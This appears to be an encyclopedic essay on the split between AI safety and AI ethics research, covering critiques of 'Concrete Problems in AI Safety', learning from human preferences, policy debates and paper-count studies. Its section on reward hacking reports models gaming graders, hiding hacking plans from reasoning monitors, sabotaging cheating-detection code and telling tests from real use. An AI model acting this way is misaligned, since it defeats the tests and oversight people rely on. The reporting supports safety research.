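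Yudkowsky took the objection much further in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that researchers can safely train a system only while it is too weak for its mistakes to be catastrophic, so its good behaviour has to carry over once it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. He considered that increase in ability a drastic distributional shift in itself, and thought many problems would first appear after it, when a failure might leave nobody to try again. He accepted that researchers could produce some of these problems earlier in a laboratory, but this would help only if they predicted the right problems and their solutions still worked on the real ones, which he doubted.

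How damaging this is depends largely on how abruptly AI improves. If each generation is only somewhat stronger than the last, researchers can check whether a method still works on the next one, and they may see it begin to fail before the failure is disastrous. A sudden jump would remove that warning. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano expected AI that resembles current systems to be easier to make safe than MIRI did, partly because one thing could go wrong and another still prevent a catastrophe. That is reassuring only if the safeguards have different weaknesses, since those with a common weakness could all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists possible causes of failure and examines which safety techniques share them.

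### Raji and Dobbe's comparison with real failures

Other critics doubted that the framework suited even present systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures, leaving out reward hacking and distributional shift. They seem to have written the short workshop paper around 2020. Inioluwa Deborah Raji had co-written the second audit of face software, Roel Dobbe was trained in control engineering, and both worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, which studies the social effects of AI.

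Their examples of unsafe exploration were two fatal crashes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida that its software failed to recognise. The car had the kind of off switch that safety researchers recommend, since the driver could override the software. He relied too heavily on the automation and took no action.

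Raji and Dobbe concluded that the main fault in both crashes was how people used the safeguards, not how the safeguards worked technically. They overstate this for the Uber crash by calling the company's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. Federal investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and traced several contributing failures to the company's culture. Software that recognised pedestrians away from crossings might also have saved the victim, whatever the managers did.

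The Netflix example is more damaging to the framework. The company released subscribers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a group of subscribers sued over their privacy. Nobody wants the robot to break the vase, but Netflix stood to gain from the release while its subscribers bore the risk, so stating the designer's wishes more accurately would not have protected them. Raji and Dobbe also objected that the framework covers only what a system does and leaves out harm from building it, such as badly paid labelling work, energy use and the collection of images of people's faces.

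Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight was a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patients' records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. In 2018 American regulators approved a new drug on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe present the hospital's decision to end the project as a consequence of this, but it cannot have been, because the article they cite for the decision appeared in 2017. They are still right that a proxy for clinical experience can leave out what doctors most need.

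"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" concluded that safety requirements should come from everyone a system affects, including people with less power than its developers, and that those people need a real way to object. It also called on researchers to derive safety problems from case studies instead of starting with theory.

Defenders of the original paper can answer that it never offered a complete theory of accidents, only a list of technical research problems, and that it named privacy and policy as separate subjects. Four cases selected by critics also cannot show how often institutions, rather than software, are to blame. But the paper's definition of an accident still assumes a designer who means well, so a company could follow all the paper's advice and knowingly harm people without the harm counting as an accident.

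Later technical work addressed part of the criticism. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) included hazards that arise in deployment among its four problems. Steinhardt and Schulman co-wrote this paper as well as the 2016 one. Hendrycks later explained that it was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. His explanation is direct evidence that long-run researchers chose near-term language to suit their audience, though it concerns the 2021 paper, not the 2016 one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) then studied existential risk using hazard analysis and systems safety, which engineers use for large processes.

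Dobbe (2025) did not think the field had changed enough. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* criticized the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by some thirty governments.

### From human comparisons to chat models

Work on scalable oversight reached commercial products within a few years. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Instead of writing a score, they had a network learn one from people's choices. A person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one. The network gave each clip a score r, and training adjusted the scores so that the formula

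P(person prefers A to B) = eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾)

fitted the choices as well as possible. A lead of one point, for example, means a 73% chance that the person prefers A. The program then learned to act in ways that earned a high score.

With about 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, one person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward. But the same method led another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

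OpenAI's researchers later applied the method to text, and Christiano eventually ran the company's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a set of models trained partly on people's rankings of several answers to the same request. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The researchers included Christiano, Schulman and Carroll Wainwright, who had worked on SafeLife. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used almost the same procedure, and other companies trained their chat models in similar ways.

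People concerned about long-run risk developed a method that makers of everyday products came to rely on. The method made language models more useful and therefore more profitable, and critics argued that this sped up the development of the systems its inventors worried about. In 2023, Christiano defended the work, arguing that its effect on the pace of AI was probably modest.

### Reward hacking since 2025

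Olah had described the five problems as long-term research questions, but by 2025 one of them, reward hacking, was a familiar fault in systems that millions of people used. A score learned from human choices is still a proxy, and it can reward flattery because people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed the flattery on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

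By then companies also trained models heavily on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a weakness in the marking. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 had done this in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, though in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time. Ignorance of what people want therefore explains o3's behaviour less well than it explained that of the systems of 2016, which Amodei had compared to small children without enough common sense.

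The problem persisted in February 2026, when the International AI Safety Report found that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations and distinguishing tests from real use more often. Both behaviors make good test results weaker evidence that a model is safe.

In March 2025 OpenAI reported an experiment that bears on the dispute about whether methods carry over. It penalised a model for planning a hack in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept hacking but stopped mentioning the plan in its reasoning. This resembles the concealment that Taylor and colleagues predicted, but the training alone can explain it. The training rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, so the model need not have understood its designers' intentions.

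In November Anthropic, which Amodei and Olah had co-founded in 2021, reported that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. In about 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant to help researchers detect cheating. Training from human preferences made the model behave well in ordinary conversation but not in longer tasks it carried out by itself. MIRI's researchers had warned of this kind of failure, in which good behaviour does not carry over to new settings. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers discovered this by testing several remedies on a current model, as Amodei had recommended in 2016, although they could not test whether it would work on a much stronger one.

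## The dispute over priorities from 2015 to 2020

Amodei and his co-authors chose problems that researchers with either concern could work on. In the same years, other researchers argued in newspapers and magazines and at a series of White House workshops about which concern deserved attention first. From 2018, a few writers proposed ways for the two sides to work together.

### Overpopulation on Mars

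Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a reporter asked him about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. Ng compared trying to stop AI from turning evil to trying to relieve overpopulation on Mars. He said people might one day die of pollution there, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later, as Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016).

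Ng thought human-level AI was very far off, perhaps hundreds of years away, and would require significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had already processed more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. He also argued that nobody could work productively on so distant a problem. He was more worried about jobs, and expected machines to displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labourers.

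Stuart Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that a long-term risk can still be a reason for concern now, because the time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives:

latest safe start = arrival of the danger − time needed to prepare

If human-level AI arrived in 2065 and people needed 50 years to learn how to control it, they would have had to begin in 2015. Nobody knew either number, and that uncertainty favours an early start, because wasting some research is better than risking disaster by starting too late.

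Russell's reply does not answer Ng's other point, that if future systems work on different principles, research on present ones may be useless however early it begins. But Ng now looks too pessimistic, since the method of learning from human comparisons that Christiano, Amodei and colleagues tested on simple programs later helped to train ChatGPT. The method may yet fail on systems that surpass people, but developing it was productive work on a problem that Ng thought nobody could usefully tackle.

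### Crawford's charge of distraction

In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft who studied the social effects of data, published the opinion article "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in The New York Times. She called worry about superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" and complained that it had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. Her examples of real problems included the COMPAS scores, which ProPublica had reported on a month earlier. She also wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were affluent white men, and that they perhaps had little else to fear from AI.

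Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, treated her article as typical of one side of the dispute. He found that many AI researchers shared her impatience with the subject (Baum 2016).

Crawford was right about the harms, and right that concern about long-run risk had attracted money and conferences. Musk's $10 million was one example, and none of the first grants it helped fund was for testing systems for racial or sexual bias. But calling that concern a distraction implies that the money or attention would otherwise have gone to problems such as discrimination, and she gave no evidence of that.

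Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to doubt that near-term and long-term AI work compete for money. Many people who worry about long-run AI start from a concern for future generations and then look for whatever could affect those generations most. Baum argued that for these people, long-run AI competes with climate change and nuclear war, and hardly at all with near-term AI. A donor of this kind who lost interest in superintelligence would more likely have funded research on pandemics than an audit of risk scores. Public attention is different, because an editor with space for one article on the dangers of AI has to choose which danger to cover.

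Crawford's remark about affluent white men may help to explain which dangers people notice first. It has no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous.

That October, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a more detailed case in Nature. "There is a blind spot in AI research" mainly argued that there were no agreed methods for assessing how AI systems affect people once the systems are in use. Crawford and Calo found existing approaches too narrow. Companies checked their legal compliance, designers tried to build values into products, and philosophers imagined driverless cars choosing whom to hit. They proposed a "social-systems analysis" that would follow a system from its conception through its use and regulation, drawing on law, sociology and anthropology. One of their examples was a Chicago police list of people at high risk of involvement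 in shootings. An evaluation found that people on the list were no more likely than similar people to become victims but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Crawford and Calo were right that there was a blind spot. ProPublica measured COMPAS's errors but not how far the scores changed sentences, and Google's retinal system had excellent test results before anyone watched nurses use it. However, Crawford and Calo also blamed fears about the future for distracting researchers, and the medical and court cases offer little support for that. Developers tested on stored records because such tests are cheap and journals accept them, and those reasons would apply even without concerns about superintelligence.

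### Etzioni's survey and the question of timing

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review in September 2016 titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had given AAAI fellows, who are senior AI researchers, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when people would achieve it. AAAI sent the question to 193 fellows, and 80 answered.

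| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5% of the respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine in November with "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Bostrom had never claimed that it was close, so a distant date did not refute him. They also cited an earlier survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

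Neither survey reliably measured what AI researchers thought. Most of the AAAI fellows did not reply to Etzioni, and Müller and Bostrom drew some of their respondents from conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, which attract people who already take the subject seriously. Even with a perfect sample, Etzioni's results would not have supported his headline, because three-quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually and he had not asked about threats. His results support the narrower claim that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence before 2041.

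A panel that included Etzioni went further that September. In the first report of the century-long study that Horvitz had set up at Stanford, it said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. In IEEE Spectrum, Russell objected that the panel had given no argument for this, and he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to defend the field when outsiders seem to attack it. Like Crawford's remark about affluent white men, Russell's suspicion explains an opinion by the group that holds it and doesn't address whether the opinion is correct.

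### The White House workshops

The main official decision in the dispute came in May 2016, when the Obama administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, announced a series of public workshops on AI. Conn (2016) described the first two workshops in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute.

Etzioni opened by arguing that there was ample time to deal with AGI and that jobs and privacy should come first. When an audience member questioned him, he added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex. Many researchers concerned with long-run risk had a similar fear, but he drew a different conclusion about urgency. Crawford spoke about holding people accountable for systems whose workings nobody can see. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who attended the event and headed an AI company's ethics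 panel, told Conn that solving this problem for government decisions now would make future systems clearer too.

The second workshop was about using AI for social good. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich explained that volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect birds and police patrol where they expect criminals, so both produce biased data. Researchers can model and remove such bias if the data vary enough, but not if the bias is extreme. Stephen Smith, who works on traffic lights that anticipate traffic, admitted that an early version had left out pedestrians. This is the same fault as in the example of the cleaning robot that breaks a vase, where the robot's objective leaves out something that matters. Conn thought such omissions could become much more serious as AI advances.

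The office also invited written comments of up to 2,000 words and received 161. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) begins with comments mostly from members of the public. A truck driver feared for his job, several people mentioned the film Terminator, and one recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* includes extracts from the specialists' comments.

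| Who wrote | View of long-run risk | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Future of Humanity Institute | Researchers can start on it now | Work on scalable oversight, reward hacking, learning people's values, and systems that do not resist interruption |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | A system may pursue a badly chosen goal too well | Technical research and international cooperation, but no broad regulation |
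| Andrew Critch, MIRI | A powerful system may find clever ways around its constraints | Training researchers to look for ways a system could fail |
| Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute | Good values in AI are not automatic | More money for research on safety, ethics and policy that companies neglect |
| Stephen Smith, AAAI | Most AI researchers doubt the prospect of superintelligence | Funding for AI safety engineering, and possibly limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions |
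| Ryan Hagemann, Niskanen Center, a think tank | Entirely speculative | No alarming language from officials |

The long-run researchers asked for research money, training and cooperation. Soares advised against broad regulation, partly because AI could save lives in the near future. AAAI was sceptical of superintelligence but more willing to consider limits, and gave high-speed financial trading as an example of decisions that people cannot follow. In its submission, Google praised both "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and Moritz Hardt's work on bias. Judging from these extracts, nobody asked the government to give up a rule against discrimination to prepare for superintelligence, though the two concerns might have competed for research grants.

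### "Little impact on current policy"

On 12 October 2016, the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Edward Felten, later an adviser to DeepMind's ethics unit, co-chaired the council's AI subcommittee. In the report, the council's technology committee concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy".

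The council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not fears about longer-term risks were justified. It also argued that the best way to build capacity for those risks was to attack risks already visible, such as risks to security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. The background to both arguments was a forecast that AI was very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years. The council also considered fairness and safety technically related, since in both cases engineers try to avoid unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that failures are unlikely.

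Researchers worried about long-run risk did not treat this as a defeat. MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI reasonable. The council had discussed signs that might help officials recognise that AGI was approaching, such as a household robot that could do the full range of chores as well as a person. Barack Obama told Wired that it would be prudent to watch for such signs.

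Later events partly support the argument about capacity. In 2023 the government chose NIST, which had run the large tests of face recognition, to house a new institute for testing the most capable AI models. NIST already had experience measuring commercial software and working with its makers. But methods for counting false matches between faces are little help in testing whether a model could assist an attack on a power grid, so the institute had to develop most of its tests from scratch.

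Later events gave less support to the claim that the policies would be almost identical. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. COMPAS and Rekognition fell far below that threshold. It made sense as a precaution against very capable models, but a government concerned only about biased scores and privacy would have had little reason to set it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

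In 2016, however, none of the specialists in MIRI's extracts had asked for such a rule, so the council was roughly right about the choices it faced then. Its reasoning holds only while the dangerous systems are too far off to regulate, and beyond its suggestions for monitoring progress, the council did not say when officials should reconsider.

### AI Now

The White House office co-hosted its last workshop in New York on 7 July 2016, with New York University. Crawford chaired it with Meredith Whittaker, who then worked at Google. They called it AI Now and limited it to effects on health care, work, inequality and ethics that were expected within ten years. The subtitle of the resulting report ends with "in the Near-Term".

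In November 2017 the two founded the AI Now Institute at the university, where Raji and Dobbe later wrote their criticism of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Its researchers, who included lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers, studied civil rights, labour, bias and the safety of critical infrastructure. Crawford and Calo had called for a similar mix of disciplines in their article. Few of the institute's researchers would have been candidates for technical AGI research jobs.

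In 2018 the institute proposed that public agencies publish an assessment of any automated decision system before using it and let outsiders challenge it. Canada's federal government adopted a similar requirement the next year. A department planning such a system must answer a questionnaire about its effects, and a higher score brings stricter duties, such as outside review or a final decision by a person. The rule directly addresses the blind spot that Crawford and Calo described. Canada adopted it while concern about long-run risk was growing, so any distraction this caused did not prevent it. But the rule applies only to decisions by government departments, so it would not cover a private company that trains a very capable model.

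### Why most AI researchers kept to present systems

In a 2018 paper, Baum asked why the two sides disagreed. He used "presentists" for people who wanted attention to go to existing AI and "futurists" for those who wanted it to go to radically transformative AI. He offered three explanations for why most AI researchers were presentists.

Baum's first explanation was practicality. AI researchers like to work on systems that exist and avoid speculation, particularly about strange possibilities. The second was respectability. Pioneers of the field had predicted human-level AI within a short time, and the disappointment contributed to periods of low funding known as AI winters. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson wrote that his colleagues feared they would "risk losing our respectability" by returning to the subject. The third was intellectual merit. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals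 by their intellectual merit and their broader impacts on society, and scientists often care more about the first. Research on long-term AI seemed to have little scientific merit because nobody could test its claims, and the possible effect of such AI on humanity did not count in its favour.

Baum based these explanations on reading and on conversations with both sides, and had no survey to confirm them. If he was right, they are evidence against the idea that near-term ethics drew researchers away from long-run safety, because most AI researchers would have avoided the long-run questions even if nobody had studied fairness. The norm of intellectual merit also discouraged fairness research, because a computer scientist who thinks society is someone else's job has no more reason to study biased risk scores than to study superintelligence.

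He found the futurists' position ironic. Many of them believe that all lives count equally, including future ones, and conclude that a small chance of affecting billions of future people matters more than present injustice. The same principle of equality leads other people to oppose racial bias in the courts.

Baum wanted to replace the division between presentists and futurists with one between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side, and he suggested three things they could do together.

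The two sides could make it a social norm for AI researchers to consider the effects of their work. Baum thought it easiest to start with near-term effects, because researchers already accept that these matter. A norm can outlast the systems that prompted it, as the norm against slavery has, so it would still apply when today's long-term AI becomes near-term. This approach was tested in 2020, when NeurIPS, the machine learning conference formerly called NIPS, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harm. The rule applied equally to a paper on face analysis and one on agents that seek resources. But researchers could satisfy it with a paragraph written after the work was finished, and the following year the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

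Baum's example of technical research was "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the later use of its ideas in chat models at least partly supports his view. MIRI's researchers objected that some methods will fail on stronger systems, so a funder who wanted to serve both near-term and long-run concerns would have to ask for evidence that a method keeps working as models improve.

Regulating near-term AI produces officials and lawyers who understand the technology, and Baum recommended fellowships that place technical experts in government. He also relayed a suggestion that laws should use general terms, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", so that they do not become obsolete. But a law that vague would have given a court no guidance in the COMPAS dispute, where Northpointe and ProPublica would each have judged what was "more beneficial" by a different measure of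 fairness.

### Links between the two concerns

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division between the camps a mistake. Both worked at Cambridge, Cave at a centre on the future of intelligence and ÓhÉigeartaigh at CSER. They argued that people concerned about the long term should follow near-term work because early research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect later outcomes. People concerned about the near term could benefit from the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

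The European Union's AI Act is a good test of both claims. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, sorted AI by purpose and set strict duties for uses such as hiring and exam marking. It had no separate duties for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. Legislators added such duties later, and the final act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A law that began with narrow AI thus became the framework for much stronger systems, as Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh would have expected. The gap in the draft also supports their second claim, since better forecasting might have led the Commission to plan for general-purpose models from the start.

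Another group at Cambridge wanted more research on the period between the near and long term. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, from the Trust & Technology Initiative, describes near-term research as a series of reactions to scandals, including the COMPAS scores and the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind, and long-run research as too abstract to guide decisions today. This is a form of the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. The group suggested looking five to fifteen years ahead, when present trends still offer some guidance and the applications are not yet entrenched. In 2015, that range would have included general-purpose chat models, though few forecasters then described anything like them.

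### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

Charlotte Stix, who coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Matthijs Maas of CSER thought the two sides could cooperate without settling their argument. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), they borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement support the same rule for different reasons and leave the deeper disagreement alone. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not share a theory of where rights come from. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

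Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public argument between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left a crude picture of that field. They took as a model the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their third case was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Three cases cannot establish that unity causes success, since united groups have also failed, but the missile case is still instructive because those scientists agreed on one concrete aim.

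They proposed four areas for agreement: norms for publishing research that others might misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. People could agree on these for different reasons. For example, someone with near-term concerns may oppose surveillance because it violates people's rights today, while someone with long-run concerns may oppose it because a regime with enough control might entrench its values indefinitely.

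Stix and Maas acknowledged the idea's weaknesses. An agreement may break down without warning when AI changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. Or people may agree only on words such as "responsible AI", the worst outcome because it would leave them with neither a policy nor an open argument.

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the oldest example of such a coalition. Human rights groups object to machines that choose whom to kill, while some long-run researchers also fear an arms race that would make advanced AI harder to control. Their alliance has lasted more than a decade. In September 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called on states to begin negotiating a binding agreement that November. Agreement among activists has evidently not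 been enough to produce a treaty, since the states with the most advanced weapons have their own reasons to resist one.

The rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act are a more successful case. The Future of Life Institute had asked for them because of the dangers of more capable systems. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute and more than fifty other experts and organisations, including Gebru, also urged legislators to cover these models, arguing that developers would otherwise pass responsibility for biased or harmful output to the businesses that used their products. The two sides were able to support the same clause without sharing a theory of risk.

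### The distraction argument since 2023

That agreement is striking because the dispute had resumed only weeks earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and John Danaher (2023) list Gebru, Raji, Whittaker and the linguist Emily Bender among the critics of the two texts.

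In 2016 Crawford had complained mainly that worry about superintelligence took attention from discrimination. The critics of 2023 added that this worry helped AI companies, by making their products seem more powerful than they were and by presenting harm as something future machines might do instead of something companies were already doing. Ng had earlier called the worry unproductive, but by October 2023 he was calling it harmful, and he accused large technology companies of encouraging fear of extinction to obtain rules that would burden their smaller competitors.

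In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued against both AI's promoters and those who predict it will bring doom. Yoshua Bengio is among those who reject the choice between the two concerns. He signed the 2019 letter against police use of Rekognition and both of the 2023 texts.

By 2026 some of the organisations Crawford's argument was aimed at were working on present harms. In March Florida's governor told state agencies to cooperate with the Future of Life Institute on AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. They planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm. Neither measure depends on beliefs about superintelligence, and the form could give researchers records of harm they would otherwise have to collect case by case.

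## What counts of papers, money and public attention show

Most people who argued over whether long-run and present-day concerns about AI distract from each other, from Kate Crawford in 2016 to the critics of the 2023 letter and statement, gave examples but no measurements. Other researchers have counted papers, traced co-authorship, surveyed AI experts and run experiments on the public. Few of these studies were designed to test for distraction, and those few tested whether worry about the long run displaces concern about present harm. The opposite claim, that near-term work displaced long-run research, is still supported almost entirely by argument.

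### Ethics words in paper titles

Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers for 28 ethics-related terms, such as "moral", "privacy" and "unemployment". The papers came from computing journals and six conferences on AI, machine learning and robotics, dating back to the early 1980s. The table shows the number of conference matches for some of the later years.

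| Year | AAAI | IJCAI | NIPS | ICML | Two robotics conferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 2013 | 2 | 5 | 1 | no data | 0 | 8 |
| 2015 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 2016 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 2017 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

No more than 2% of any conference's titles matched in any of these years. Prates and colleagues also searched for long-established AI terms, such as "planning", and fashionable ones, such as "deep learning". The fashionable terms became much more common from the early 2010s, without a similar rise in the ethics terms.

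A title search misses papers that raise ethics only in the text. The researchers therefore checked how often a word in a paper's abstract also appeared in its title. This happened 11.5% of the time for ethics words and 8.7% for other words, so a title search undercounts ethics less than it does ordinary AI topics.

The journal figures are harder to believe. In one group of engineering journals, on subjects such as neural networks and fuzzy systems, 32% of titles from 1992 supposedly matched an ethics term. The word "law" may have inflated the count, since engineers often write about control laws, but the researchers tried to remove unrelated uses by hand. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the highest share for the journals at 8%.

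The choice of words is a bigger problem for anyone interested in the two concerns. The list omits "fairness" and "discrimination", as well as "safety", "alignment" and "superintelligence". It includes "fooled", which picks up technical work on tricking image classifiers. Neither "Gender Shades" nor "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contains any of the 28 terms in its title. The gap affected the counts, since a search with this list would miss two papers from NIPS in 2017: "Counterfactual Fairness", which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus co-wrote, and the paper by Christiano, Amodei and colleagues on learning from human preferences.

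Much fairness research also appeared outside the main tracks of established conferences, the only venues Prates and colleagues covered. They acknowledged that workshops might have paid more attention to ethics. The workshop that Hardt and Barocas started in 2014 led to a separate conference, now called FAccT, which first met in 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit there.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), from Stanford University, extended the conference counts using the same list of words. According to its text, papers on the ethics of AI more than doubled from 2015 to 2020, though its charts end in 2019. But the conferences were growing too. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) accepted 403 papers in 2015 and 1,428 in 2019, so the number of papers on a topic could double there while its share fell. The report's editors noted that the average number of ethics words per title remained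 low.

These counts can't show whether either field crowded out the other, because they combine near-term and long-run papers in one total. If fairness papers had replaced papers on the control of superintelligence, or the reverse, the total could have stayed the same. The counts do give a rough idea of scale. Even if the true number of papers in 2017 was several times 24, the six conferences published thousands that dealt with neither concern. Either field could have grown a great deal by recruiting researchers who worked on neither, without taking anyone from the other.

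### Who writes papers with whom

A later study separated the two fields and asked how often their members work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, kept the papers that contained at least one, and had a language model discard irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers. Each paper received a score:

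score = safety terms ÷ (safety terms + ethics terms)

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. The researchers scored each author the same way, using all of that person's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

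Their main measure was homophily, the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. Among authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the camps counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figures for both camps. For every 100 links between safety and ethics, the percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 links within a camp out of 591, or 83.1%. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to camp, about 51% of the links would have been within a camp.

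This calculation works only if everyone counted belongs to either safety or ethics, but half of these authors had mixed scores. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the fields. Assigning them to a side would mean that many links "within safety" join people who also work on ethics. Either way, the result does not support their claim that four in five collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

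Some of the homophily also comes from the method. When two people write a safety paper together, its terms count towards both of their scores, which makes them more likely to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, which rules out chance but doesn't remove this effect.

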